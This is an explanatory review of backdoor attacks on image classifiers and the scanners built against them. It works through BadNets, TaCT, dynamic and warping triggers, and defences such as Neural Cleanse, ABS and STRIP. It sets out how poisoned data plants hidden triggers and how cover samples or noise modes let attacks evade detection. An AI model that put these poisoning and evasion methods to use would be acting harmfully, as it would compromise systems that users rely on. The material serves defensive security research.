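# Backdoor attacks that give different parts of a class different triggers, and the scanners built to find them

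## What a backdoored model is and what a defender can check

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a machine-learning model. The model performs about as well as a clean one on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger, it gives the answer the attacker chose in advance. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a model that recognised US street signs well but classified stop signs as speed limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, gives the example of a face-recognition model that identifies anybody as Bill Gates when a certain symbol appears in the picture.

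Since then, researchers who hide backdoors have competed with researchers who build scanners, programs that decide whether a finished model contains a backdoor. Many scanners look for a single pattern that activates the backdoor on every input. *LOTUS* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack meant to leave no such pattern. The attack splits one class of images into secret groups and ties a separate trigger to each.

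### From labelled images to a planted behaviour

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a list of probabilities, one per class. The class with the highest probability is the model's answer. For example, a classifier for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign images that researchers often use in tests, returns 43 probabilities, one for each kind of sign. The classifier computes these probabilities through layers of arithmetic that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. An image network commonly has millions of weights.

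Training is the search for good weights. It needs training data, which means images that each come with a label naming the correct class (GTSRB supplies 39,209 for training). It also needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the label. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, that number is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labelled class. A stop sign that gets probability 0.9 for "stop" costs about 0.1, and one that gets only 0.1 costs about 2.3. The training procedure adjusts the weights Θ a little at a time to make the total small:

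Θ* = arg min Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

Here F_Θ is the model, xᵢ is the i-th image, zᵢ is its label and L is the loss. After training, the user tests the model on held-out images, which it was not trained on. Its accuracy is the share of these images it classifies correctly.

Training lowers the loss on whatever image-label pairs it receives, whether or not the labels are true. Suppose an attacker copies a few stop-sign photographs, adds a small yellow square to each, labels the copies "speed limit" and mixes them into the training data. Weights with a low total loss must now classify plain stop signs as "stop" and stop signs with a square as "speed limit". Gu and colleagues picture this as two networks side by side, one that classifies signs normally and one that detects the trigger, with a last layer that lets the detector override the classifier. If the user has fixed the architecture, the attacker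 cannot add a second network, so one set of weights must do both jobs. Training on the poisoned data finds such a set.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering a small share of the training set. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) defines this share, the poisoning rate, as ε = M/N, where M is the number of altered samples and N is the size of the training set. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences, tests rates from 0.1% to 10%; on GTSRB, 0.1% is about 39 images. An attack can also work when every label is correct. In a clean-label attack, the attacker stamps the trigger on images that already belong to the target class, the class the trigger is meant to produce. A person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong, but the model still learns to associate the trigger with that class.

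### The stamping formula

Applying a trigger to an input is known as stamping. For a trigger that is a pattern laid over the image, the formula is

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·p

where x is the clean image, p the pattern, x' the stamped image and m the mask, a grid of values between 0 and 1 that fixes how much of the pattern shows at each pixel. Take one pixel of a greyscale image, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Let the clean value be 40 and the pattern's value 240.

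- With m = 0 the result is 1·40 + 0·240 = 40, and the pixel stays as it was.
- With m = 1 the result is 0·40 + 1·240 = 240, and the pattern replaces the pixel.
- With m = 0.25 the result is 0.75·40 + 0.25·240 = 90, a faint trace of the pattern over the original.

A sticker-like trigger has m = 1 inside a small region and 0 everywhere else. A 3×3 patch on a 32×32 image changes 9 of 1,024 pixels, less than one per cent. To make a faint overlay instead, an attacker sets m to a small value across the whole image.

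Some triggers do not fit this formula well. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023), which uses the same notation except that it writes t for the pattern, separates patching attacks, which change a local region, from transforming attacks, which change the whole image. An Instagram-style colour filter is a transforming attack, and so is a slight warping that people can hardly see. The trigger in such an attack is a function T and the stamped image is T(x), so the change at each pixel depends on the image underneath. A defender who searches only for a small mask and a pattern may therefore be looking for the wrong kind of trigger.

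### Who the attacker is, and what the defender holds

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, trace the danger of backdoors to any training process that the user does not fully control. How much control the attacker has makes a large difference. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) distinguishes partial control from full control, and most later work makes a similar distinction.

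An attacker with partial control may only be able to add data. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out that demand for ever larger training sets has led developers to automate and outsource data collection, without trustworthy people supervising what comes in. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) recount an example from a 2023 security conference. Some large datasets are stored in pieces on many separate web domains, and anyone who buys an expired domain can serve altered images to every developer who still downloads from it. Such an attacker chooses the trigger and the poisoned images, but not the network, the loss or the length of training.

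An attacker with full control, which LOTUS assumes, trains the model and hands it over. In the version Gu and colleagues describe, the user sends a network design to an outside trainer and accepts the returned weights if their accuracy on held-out images reaches a threshold a*. Someone who downloads a trained model from an online repository is in much the same position. The attacker can do anything that leaves the accuracy intact, including poisoning the data, changing the training settings, and even setting weights by hand. In some of these attacks, the attacker trains the trigger and the weights together so that each suits the other.

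The LOTUS paper gives the defender white-box access to the finished model, including all its weights, and a small set of clean images for each class. This is fairly standard. Abad and colleagues describe a clean holdout set as the usual assumption in the literature, and *BEAGLE* mentions about 100 clean images per model. The defender does not have the trigger and does not know which class is the target or whether there is a backdoor at all. The defender usually lacks the training data too, as *Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (2020) notes.

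Measuring the model's accuracy on the clean images is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because none of those images carries the trigger that sets off the planted behaviour, and the attacker has every reason to keep ordinary accuracy high. The street-sign model in *BadNets* lost less than 1% accuracy on clean images. Guessing triggers at random is also impractical, even if many near-copies of the trigger would also work, because a 3×3 colour patch at one fixed position can be filled in 256²⁷, or roughly 10⁶⁵, ways.

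A defender with white-box access can compute how the output would shift if each pixel changed slightly, and follow those shifts towards a pattern that produces a given class. Reese and colleagues remark that this property of image models greatly helped trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a pattern that makes the model assign clean inputs to one label. How well the search works depends heavily on which inputs the trigger affects.

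### On which inputs a trigger works

The traffic-sign classifier will serve for all the cases. The attacker wants the answer "speed limit".

In a universal attack, a yellow square makes the model classify any sign as "speed limit". In a label-specific attack, the square works only on stop signs, the victim class, and the model still classifies a yield sign with a square as a yield sign. To get this behaviour, the attacker also trains the model on other signs that carry the square but keep their correct labels. Without these examples, the model may learn to classify any sign with a square as "speed limit". Reese and colleagues describe taking this precaution in the models they built to test scanners.

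A sample-specific attack uses a function known only to the attacker to compute a new trigger pattern from each photograph, rather than adding the same square to all of them. The pattern computed for one stop sign may therefore do nothing on another.

Backdoor attacks differ in which inputs they work on and in whether the pattern stays the same from input to input. The names in the literature blur these two properties. An attack can be both label-specific and sample-specific. Attacks called universal here are elsewhere called "global" or "source-agnostic", label-specific attacks are also called "class-conditional" or "source-specific", and attacks with a changing pattern are also called "dynamic". The LOTUS paper classes its attack as label-specific and dynamic, although the attack uses only a handful of fixed patterns, one for each group within the victim class.

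Suppose a defender has one clean image from each of the 42 classes other than "speed limit". A universal trigger that works perfectly flips all 42 to "speed limit", while a label-specific trigger that works perfectly flips only one. A search for patterns that flip the whole batch therefore gets a strong signal from the universal trigger but almost none from the label-specific one, even if it tries exactly the right square. The defender can fix this by searching one class at a time, but that requires many more searches.

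### Where a defender can step in

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) sorts defences by stage, aim and the access they require. Most defences for classifiers intervene at one of five points.

- **The training data.** The defender looks for poisoned samples before training, or trains in a way that keeps the backdoor from taking hold. Both need the data, which rules them out for a downloaded model.
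- **The finished model.** A scanner examines the weights or searches for a trigger, and returns a verdict on the model as a whole.
- **Incoming inputs.** A filter in front of the running model rejects or cleans suspicious images. One such method, STRIP, lays other images over the input; if the answer hardly varies, a trigger is probably overriding everything else in the picture.
- **Repair.** Mitigation changes the model to remove a backdoor, for instance by further training on clean images or by pruning suspect neurons. Some accuracy usually goes with it, and if the model was clean that loss bought nothing.
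- **Forensics after an attack.** The defender has captured some stamped inputs and works back from them to the trigger and the type of attack. *BEAGLE* goes a step further and builds scanners for other models from what it recovers. This defender holds the one thing that the others lack, actual examples of the trigger.

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that nearly 60% cover defences that act after training, 33% during it, and fewer than 5% before it. They consider this lopsided because a defender who starts with a finished model has to assume that the attack has already succeeded, and earlier stages offer more effective ways to stop it. This criticism is fair for a company that trains its own models.

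In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began TrojAI, a programme that focused on inspecting finished models. In its final report, Reese and colleagues explain that it did so because many organisations get their models from vendors or open repositories, or adapt an existing model to a new task. These organisations see little or nothing of the original data and training, so they can check only the model itself.

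The same report says that hidden triggers are not currently turning up in the wild, and that experiments applying TrojAI's detection methods to models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. These findings are perhaps less reassuring than they seem, because a search can only rule out backdoors that its detectors can find.

### Counting successes and mistakes

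Benign accuracy (BA) is a backdoored model's accuracy on clean inputs, and attack success rate (ASR) is the share of stamped inputs that it assigns to the target class. Suppose the sign classifier gets 940 of 1,000 clean test images right and classifies 188 of 200 stamped stop signs as "speed limit". Its BA and ASR are then both 94%. If a model of the same design without the backdoor gets 945 clean images right, the backdoor has lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, too little for a user to notice.

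The ASR means little unless the reader knows which images were stamped. Suppose the same label-specific backdoor is tested on 100 stamped images from each of the 42 non-target classes, and it flips 94 of the stop signs and nothing else. The ASR over the whole batch is 94 out of 4,200, or about 2%, even though the attack succeeds on 94% of the signs the attacker cares about.

A low ASR doesn't by itself show that a repair worked. Wu and colleagues also report robust accuracy, the share of stamped inputs that the model assigns to their original class. If mitigation lowers the ASR to 5% but the model labels only 60% of stamped stop signs "stop", it still mislabels the remaining 35%, though not as the class the attacker chose.

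A scanner's true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. A scanner that flags 40 of 50 backdoored models and 5 of 50 clean ones has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. But in a repository of 1,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors, a scanner with the same rates would flag 8 backdoored models and 99 clean ones, so only about one in thirteen flagged models would have a backdoor.

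False alarms are also hard to avoid, because a pattern can make an honestly trained model misclassify images even though nobody planted it. The model may be bad at telling two signs apart, or it may have adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly, after training, to produce a wrong answer. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and that many were just misclassification errors, which the competing teams had to learn to filter out.

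## 2017–2019: One trigger for all inputs, and the first scanners

Researchers built the first scanners in 2018 and 2019 to catch universal triggers, and tested them on attacks from those years. Later sections describe how these scanners perform against triggers that work on fewer inputs.

### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues first tried their attack on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They poisoned the training set by adding copies of random images with a trigger stamped on them. Their smallest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. That corner is always dark in the original images, so no clean image could set off the backdoor by accident.

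The simplest version relabeled stamped images of one digit as another, and the researchers tested all 90 ordered pairs of digits. With the single-pixel trigger, the network failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of stamped images, and its error on clean images rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. A second version relabeled every stamped digit as the next digit up, and the network gave that label more than 99% of the time.

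The street-sign model sorted US signs into three broad classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a Post-it-sized sticker near the bottom of the sign. Gu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three sticker designs. The ASR on stop signs was 90.3% for a yellow square, 94.2% for a picture of a bomb and 93.7% for a flower. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the photograph as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

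They then looked inside a street-sign model. A network consists of layers of neurons, each of which combines the previous layer's outputs into one number, its activation. In the last convolutional layer (convolutional layers pick out visual features), three groups of neurons became active only when the sticker was present. These neurons kept responding to the sticker after the researchers retrained the final layers to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained model correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the sticker. Several defences target neurons of this kind.

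None of these attacks sends every image to one class. The version of BadNets that does this comes from Neural Cleanse (Wang et al.), which describes BadNets as stamping a trigger on a random subset of the training images, whatever their class, and giving them all the same target label. Neural Cleanse also defines a backdoor as a pattern that sends arbitrary inputs to one label. Later papers that report a result "on BadNets" usually mean this universal version.

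### Neural Cleanse

For every class, Wang and colleagues search for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign all inputs to that class, then check whether one class has a suspiciously small pattern. In a clean traffic-sign model, a pattern that turns every sign into "speed limit" has to cover much of the image, because it must outweigh the features of 42 other kinds of sign. In a backdoored model, the attacker's 4×4-pixel square is enough.

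For each class t, δ(t) is the size of the smallest pattern that sends images of all other classes to t, and |T| is the size of the attacker's trigger. If t is the target class, then δ(t) ≤ |T|, because the trigger is one such pattern. The target class therefore stands out if |T| is far smaller than δ for every other class.

1. The defender picks a class t and treats it as the suspected target.
2. The program stamps a batch of clean images with a trial mask m and pattern p, and computes how far the model's answers are from t.
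3. It adjusts m and p a little to reduce that distance and to shrink the mask, while the model's weights stay fixed. It repeats this until the result settles.
4. It records the size of the final mask and moves on to the next class.

In the stamping notation used earlier, the program solves

min over m, p of Σₓ L(F_Θ((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·|m|

The first term is the usual classification loss, with t in place of the true label. The second penalizes the pattern's size, where |m| is the sum of the mask's values over all pixels. Without this penalty, the search could paint a whole speed limit sign over each image. The weight λ balances the two terms, and the program adjusts it during the search so that the pattern keeps flipping more than 99% of the clean images to t.

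This gives one mask size per class. To decide whether the smallest is unusual, Wang and colleagues compute an anomaly index for each size s:

anomaly index = |s − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between the mask sizes and their median. For normally distributed data, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation, so an index of 2 means the mask size is about two standard deviations from the median. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

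Take a model with ten classes and these invented mask sizes:

20, 92, 95, 97, 99, 101, 102, 104, 106, 110

The median is 100, halfway between 99 and 101. The sorted distances from it are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 80, so the MAD is 4.5. The denominator is 1.4826 × 4.5, or about 6.67. The class with a mask size of 20 has an index of 80/6.67, about 12, and the scanner flags it. The next smallest mask, 92, has an index of 1.2.

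Using the mean and standard deviation instead would give the same class a score just under 3, because the outlier lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation but hardly changes the median. But the index can be too sensitive when the other sizes are close together. If the smallest mask were 86 instead of 20, its index would be 2.1, and the scanner would flag the class even though its mask is only 14% below the median.

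Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They trained four themselves, stamping a white square that covered about 1% of the image onto 10% to 20% of the training data. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier project, Trojan Attack, with triggers designed to activate particular neurons. All six models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The scanner was less precise at identifying the target class. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it flagged the target along with 23 classes without a backdoor.

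The trigger that the search finds may differ from the one the attacker planted. For the traffic-sign model, the inverted trigger was in the right place and had a mask size of 14.7, compared with 16 for the original. For one Trojan Attack model, the inverted trigger worked just as well as the original, but it was in a different part of the image and had a mask size of 311, compared with 3,481. Such a trigger is good enough for a scanner, but it could badly mislead someone who wants to know what the attacker used.

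An inverted trigger can also help repair the model. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the clean training data, stamped the inverted trigger on a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels and trained the model on this set for one more pass. On traffic signs, this cut the ASR from 97.4% to 0.14% but also lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 92.9%. Further training on clean images alone left the ASR at 95.7%.

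The search is less reliable for large triggers. On 32×32 traffic-sign images, the anomaly index fell below 2 once the attacker's square grew beyond 14×14 pixels. The formula also covers only fixed patterns laid over the image. Wang, Mei and colleagues later tried to remove this restriction with FeatRE, the method in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*.

Another weakness of Neural Cleanse is that its result can depend on the random starting point of its search. In *ABS*, a competing team, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), ran it on a backdoored model for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The target class was "airplane" and the trigger was a yellow rectangle. The search found something close to the rectangle 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, it produced a shape that probably represented a wing, a feature any airplane classifier might learn.

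### ABS and its score

Liu and colleagues tried to avoid such false leads by looking at neurons first. Their method, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), is named after experiments in which doctors apply a current to part of a brain and watch what happens. ABS runs the model on a clean image and holds all but one of the neurons in a layer at their observed values. It then varies the remaining neuron's activation and records how the output for each class changes. In a backdoored model, a single neuron may push the output for one class far above the rest on every image.

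To rank the neurons, the program measures how far each one can raise each class on each image, and keeps the lowest value for each class. The neuron's score is its highest value for any class minus its second-highest. Suppose a neuron can raise "speed limit" by 9, 8 and 10 on three images of other signs, and its lowest value for every other class is at most 1. Its score is then at least 8 − 1 = 7. If a neuron can raise "speed limit" by 12 on one image but only by 1 on another, its value for that class is at most 1. Keeping the lowest value matters because a neuron for an ordinary feature may have a large effect on only some images.

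A high score doesn't prove that a neuron is part of a backdoor, so for each of the ten best candidates, the program searches for a small trigger that makes the neuron highly active while changing the other neurons in its layer as little as possible. This search tends to fail in a clean model, because neurons respond to overlapping parts of the image and a pattern that excites one of them disturbs many others. Liu and colleagues argue that a backdoor neuron is easier to activate without affecting others, since the trigger has to work whatever else is in the image. They also search for triggers that are simple image filters, which Neural Cleanse handles poorly.

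The final score is the attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger, or REASR. The program constructs the trigger from 30% of the clean images, stamps it on the rest and measures the percentage that the model then classifies as the suspected target. To decide whether the model is backdoored, Liu and colleagues compare this score with those of 100 randomly chosen neurons. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), the released code uses a simpler rule and counts a model as backdoored if its REASR is above 88%.

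Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, far more than anyone had before. Most backdoored models scored 100%. The lowest, at 77%, was the street-sign detector with the bomb sticker from *BadNets*, but the clean detector scored only 5%. Backdoored models were harder to tell from clean ones on CIFAR-10, where a few clean models reached 80% and some backdoored ones scored only 90%. With one clean image per class, the program had only ten images, so a single image could move the score by ten points or more.

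The high scores on clean models came from a natural feature of the deer class. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, so the inverted "triggers" looked like antlers, and pasting a pair onto other images made the models classify them as deer. This kind of false alarm is a reason for caution about the team's scan of 30 downloaded models, which found suspicious behaviour in at least one. The TrojAI teams had the same problem.

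ABS needs far fewer images than Neural Cleanse. Liu and colleagues report that, with triggers covering 6% of a CIFAR-10 image, Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of backdoors when it had all 50,000 training images and 20% when it had one image per class. Liu and colleagues built ABS, so they were testing a rival tool.

ABS's reliance on one neuron is a more serious weakness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ABS may fail if several neurons have to act together. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) describes an attack designed to exploit this weakness, in which the backdoor activates only if the image contains both a yellow triangle and a red square, and reports that the attack easily gets past ABS. Stimulating groups of neurons would need little new code, but the number of possible groups is enormous.

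### STRIP, Spectral Signatures and Fine-Pruning

Some early defences do not search for the trigger. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the input filter mentioned earlier, which makes several copies of an incoming image and blends each with a different clean image. When a handwritten 8 is blended with a 3 in one copy and a 5 in another, the model's predictions usually vary between copies, unless the 8 carries a trigger.

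The filter measures this confusion by entropy. If yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for the n-th blended copy, then

H = (1/N) · Σₙ (−Σᵢ yₙᵢ · log₂ yₙᵢ)

A copy adds 0 to the inner sum if the model is certain of its class, and 1 if the model splits its probability evenly between two classes. The formula measures how unsure the model is about each copy, not how often its answer changes from copy to copy, although the two usually increase together.

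A defender can set the threshold without seeing a trigger. On one CIFAR-10 model, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Gao and colleagues assumed these values were normally distributed and set the threshold at 0.28 so that the filter would wrongly reject about 1% of clean images. The filter missed none of the 2,000 stamped images. Its worst result at the same 1% rejection rate was on MNIST with a small square trigger, where it missed 1.85% of stamped images. Ten copies per image were enough on traffic signs, and the check took about 6 milliseconds, somewhat longer than classification.

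Spectral Signatures works on training data. Tran, Li and Madry introduced it in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The idea is that a model trained on poisoned data represents stamped images differently from the genuine members of their class. Suppose the images labelled "speed limit" include 950 real speed limit signs and 50 stamped stop signs. As *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) sets out, the defender trains a model on everything and takes its internal representation R(x) of each image, a long list of activations. The defender then computes the class average R̄ and uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the direction v along which the images differ most from that average. Each image gets the score

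s(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

If the 50 stamped images all carry the same square, their representations should all shift the same way. The direction v points roughly along that shift, so the stamped images get the highest scores. The defender removes the top scorers and retrains the model. In the original experiments, this often removed every poisoned image and brought the error on stamped test images to within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data.

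The spectral signatures defense fails if the shift between the model's representations of poisoned and genuine images is small. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisoned images that the model hardly separated from genuine ones of the target class. Each class tested contained 100 poisoned images, and the threshold let the defense flag 135 images. In most tests it found none of the poisoned images, even though the researchers had specified which class to examine. In its best test it found almost half.

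Fine-Pruning repairs a model without determining whether it has a backdoor. The defender runs clean images through the model, removes the neurons that stay inactive, and then fine-tunes the rest by training it a little further on clean data. The pruning targets neurons that respond only to the trigger, like those in *BadNets*. An attacker who expects this can train the backdoor into neurons that clean images also activate. Pruning would then miss it, but *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) explains that fine-tuning can still erase what those neurons learned about the trigger.

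*Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports that its method completely disabled most backdoors with a fixed target. It was less effective against a traffic-sign attack that aimed only to cause any wrong answer, where it cut the attacker's success from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% if the attacker had prepared for pruning. Wang and colleagues found that fine-pruning quickly reduced the accuracy of their own traffic-sign model.

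### Where the methods rely on a universal trigger

The triggers in these papers are mostly both universal and fixed from image to image, but the methods do not all need both properties.

Neural Cleanse searches for a single pattern that makes a model assign a whole batch of images from different classes to one target class. Wang and colleagues tested it on a traffic-sign model with nine triggers for the same target, all white squares in different positions. One run found and removed only one trigger. After three rounds of searching and repair, the success rate of all nine was below 5%.

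A trigger that works on only one class is harder for the scanner to find. In the invented example, the attacker's small pattern would no longer flip inputs from the other classes, so the mask for the target class might be 96 instead of 20. That would give an anomaly index of about 0.7, and the scanner would pass the model. Wang and colleagues suggest searching every pair of victim and target classes separately. They planted a backdoor for one pair of MNIST digits, and this version found it. For 43 classes of traffic signs, this would take 1,806 searches instead of 43, although they think a divide-and-conquer method could reduce the number.

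ABS assumes that the trigger works on any class both when it keeps the lowest effect across all images and when it computes the REASR. A trigger that works only on stop signs would score poorly on both measures. Liu and colleagues state that they assume one trigger per target class and that it works on any input, though they see some potential for handling class-specific triggers under further assumptions. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) lists several triggers for one target as a case ABS cannot handle.

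STRIP can handle several triggers. Gao and colleagues planted ten for one target class, and STRIP detected them all because each still worked on any image. But STRIP requires a trigger to keep working when the image carrying it is blended with images from other classes. If a trigger works only on stop signs, it may fail when a stop sign is blended with a yield sign.

Gao and colleagues tested a partial version of this, using a trigger meant for seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It worked on 98.2% of images from those classes, but also on 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks, so the attacker had not confined it very well. Images stamped with the trigger still had visibly different entropy from clean ones, but Gao and colleagues conclude that a defender without any stamped examples probably couldn't use the difference. They leave such triggers to future work.

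Spectral Signatures depends mainly on the shared pattern. Mislabelled stop signs should stand out among speed limit signs even if the trigger works on nothing else, so confining the trigger to one class is not an obvious way to evade it. Using many different patterns might work, because the shifts could then point in different directions. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) tests the method with several directions rather than just the first. Fine-Pruning requires only a backdoor that ordinary images leave mostly inactive or that further training can erase, so it does not directly depend on either property. A single fixed pattern probably makes such a backdoor more likely, since a few dedicated neurons can recognise it.

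*FaceHack* (2020) claims that ABS, Neural Cleanse and STRIP work only against attacks that send all classes to one target. The claim is too strong for Neural Cleanse, given the MNIST result, but one pair of digits is weak evidence that the pairwise search works in general. That search still assumes that a single pattern works on every image in the victim class.

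## 2020–2023: Triggers tied to a class or to a single input

Neural Cleanse and ABS look for a pattern that works on images of every class. From 2019, several research groups built backdoors that leave no such pattern, or at least none that those scanners could easily find. Some used a fixed pattern that worked only on images of one class. Others computed a new pattern for each image, or distorted the image instead of adding anything to it. In response, defenders developed better searches, scanners that do not reconstruct a trigger, and new ways to repair a suspect model.

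### TaCT and its cover samples

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) first studied how a universal trigger arises, then tried to confine one. They pasted a small box on 200 GTSRB images of a single class, about 0.5% of the training set, and gave those images the target label. The trained model classified 99.6% of stamped images from that class as the target. It did the same for 54.6% of stamped images across all classes, although it had seen the box on only one class in training. With 2,000 stamped training images from ten classes, this share rose to 95.8%. The box worked even on random images that belonged to no class. The model had evidently learned to recognise the box largely regardless of the image underneath.

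Their attack, TaCT (targeted contamination attack), prevents this with cover samples, which are images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, such as yield signs with a yellow square. The attacker only has to add data and does not need to control training.

The attack needs few cover samples to limit the trigger's effect mostly to the victim class. Tang and colleagues kept the mislabelled images at 2% of the training set and varied the number of cover samples. When cover samples made up 0.1% of the set, the model classified 97.0% of stamped images from the victim class as the target class, along with 12.1% of stamped images from other classes. At 0.6%, the rate for other classes fell to 4.8%, and adding more cover samples hardly lowered it further.

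TaCT violates Neural Cleanse's assumption that the trigger flips a mixed batch of images. Tang and colleagues ran the scanner's original code on 1,376 models infected with TaCT. The target class had an anomaly index above 2 in only 89 of them, or 6.5%. So did 3,096 of the 57,792 harmless classes, or 5.4%, so a high index barely distinguished target classes from harmless ones. The original code searches over all classes at once, and a separate search for each pair of classes might have done better.

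STRIP relies on the trigger still working after the defender blends the image with others. Tang and colleagues gave it an unrealistic advantage by blending each input only with images from the victim class. It still rejected 54.2% of clean traffic signs when set to catch 95% of signs stamped with the trigger.

They also claim that TaCT defeats Spectral Signatures, but they omit the results. They argue instead that Spectral Signatures is similar to Activation Clustering, a defence that splits each class's representations into two clusters and that failed in their tests. When they plotted the representations along their two main directions, the stamped images were mixed in with genuine members of the target class. This is some evidence that confining a trigger to one class also hides the poisoned data, though two directions are a small part of what a network represents.

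Their own defence, SCAn, relies on the two groups still being different. It models the representation of an image as

r = μ + ε

where μ is the identity of the class and ε is variation such as lighting or pose. SCAn assumes that the variation follows the same distribution in every class, and estimates that distribution from a small clean set. It then tests whether the images in each class fit one identity or a mixture of two. A "speed limit" class that contains disguised stop signs should fit two. But the test needs the stamped images themselves, from the training data or from inputs to the running model, so it cannot vet a downloaded model before anyone attacks it.

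### A different pattern for each image

In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) replaced the fixed pattern with one generated for each image. They trained a second network, the generator g, to turn an image x into a pattern g(x) meant to work only on that image.

The attacker trains the classifier and the generator together. For each training image, the program picks one of three modes at random:

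- In attack mode (10% of the time), it stamps the image with its own pattern and uses the target label.
- In cross-trigger mode (10%), it stamps the image with a pattern made for a different image and keeps the correct label.
- In clean mode (80%), it leaves the image and label alone.

A further loss keeps the generator from producing the same pattern every time:

L_div = ‖x − x'‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x')‖

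If two quite different images get nearly the same pattern, the denominator is small and the loss is large.

Nguyen and Tran tested the contributions of cross-trigger mode and the diversity loss by removing each in turn on CIFAR-10. Without cross-trigger mode, the generator still made different patterns for different images, but almost any pattern worked on any image. Neural Cleanse easily detected this model, with an anomaly index of 9.43. Without the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern for every image. The classifier then had to give the same stamped image both its true label and the target label, and its accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing.

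With both parts in place, the ASR was above 99% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. When an image carried another image's pattern, the classifier still gave the correct class 88.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 96.8% on GTSRB. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the three models, because no small pattern changed the predicted class of every image in the batch. ABS has a similar difficulty in principle, because it confirms a candidate trigger by trying it on other images. STRIP fails because it blends images, and a blended image no longer matches its pattern.

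However, the attacker must control the training and run the generator on every image to be attacked, and Nguyen and Tran concede that the patterns look unnatural. The attack also isn't label-specific, since any image of any class can be attacked if it gets its own pattern.

### Warping instead of stamping

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses the same slight distortion as the trigger for every image. The attacker generates this distortion once by moving each point in a 4×4 control grid a little in a random direction, then interpolating between the points to get a smooth displacement for every pixel. Each pixel in the warped image takes its value from its displaced position in the original.

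WaNet is a universal attack, but it violates the assumption that a trigger consists of a mask and a pattern, because the same warp may lighten a pixel in one photograph and darken the same pixel in another.

In Nguyen and Tran's first attempts, Neural Cleanse still found a small "trigger" of scattered points, because the model had learned to detect pixel-level artefacts of the warping rather than the warp itself. They fixed this by adding images with randomly altered warps and correct labels, which made up 20% of the training data. They call this noise mode. Like cover samples and cross-trigger mode, it shows the model near misses so that it learns a narrower rule. In all three attacks, the correctly labelled near misses account for much of the evasion.

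The models had an ASR of 98.8% on GTSRB and 99.6% on CIFAR-10, and Neural Cleanse scored them below its detection threshold. After explaining how the attack worked, the researchers showed 40 people 25 real traffic signs mixed with 25 altered ones. The participants were wrong about 28% of the images, compared with at most 7.7% for four earlier attacks. The altered signs they spotted most often included a circular sign that was not quite round and one with a slightly curved edge. When the researchers used a phone to photograph altered images on a screen, the attack still succeeded on 96% of them.

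### Hidden messages and learned noise

In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) described an attack, usually called ISSBA, that borrows from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures. An encoder network hides a short string, such as the name of the target class, in each image as noise that differs from image to image. During the encoder's training, a decoder learns to read the string back. The attacker puts the encoded images in the training data with the target label, and the classifier that the victim trains on this data learns to associate the hidden string with the target.

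With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.5% on 200 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and 100% on a set of celebrity faces. With 2% poisoned, the ASR was still above 95%. Li and colleagues judge that the altered images look natural, although the largest change to a pixel value in the ImageNet tests was about 83 on the 0–255 scale.

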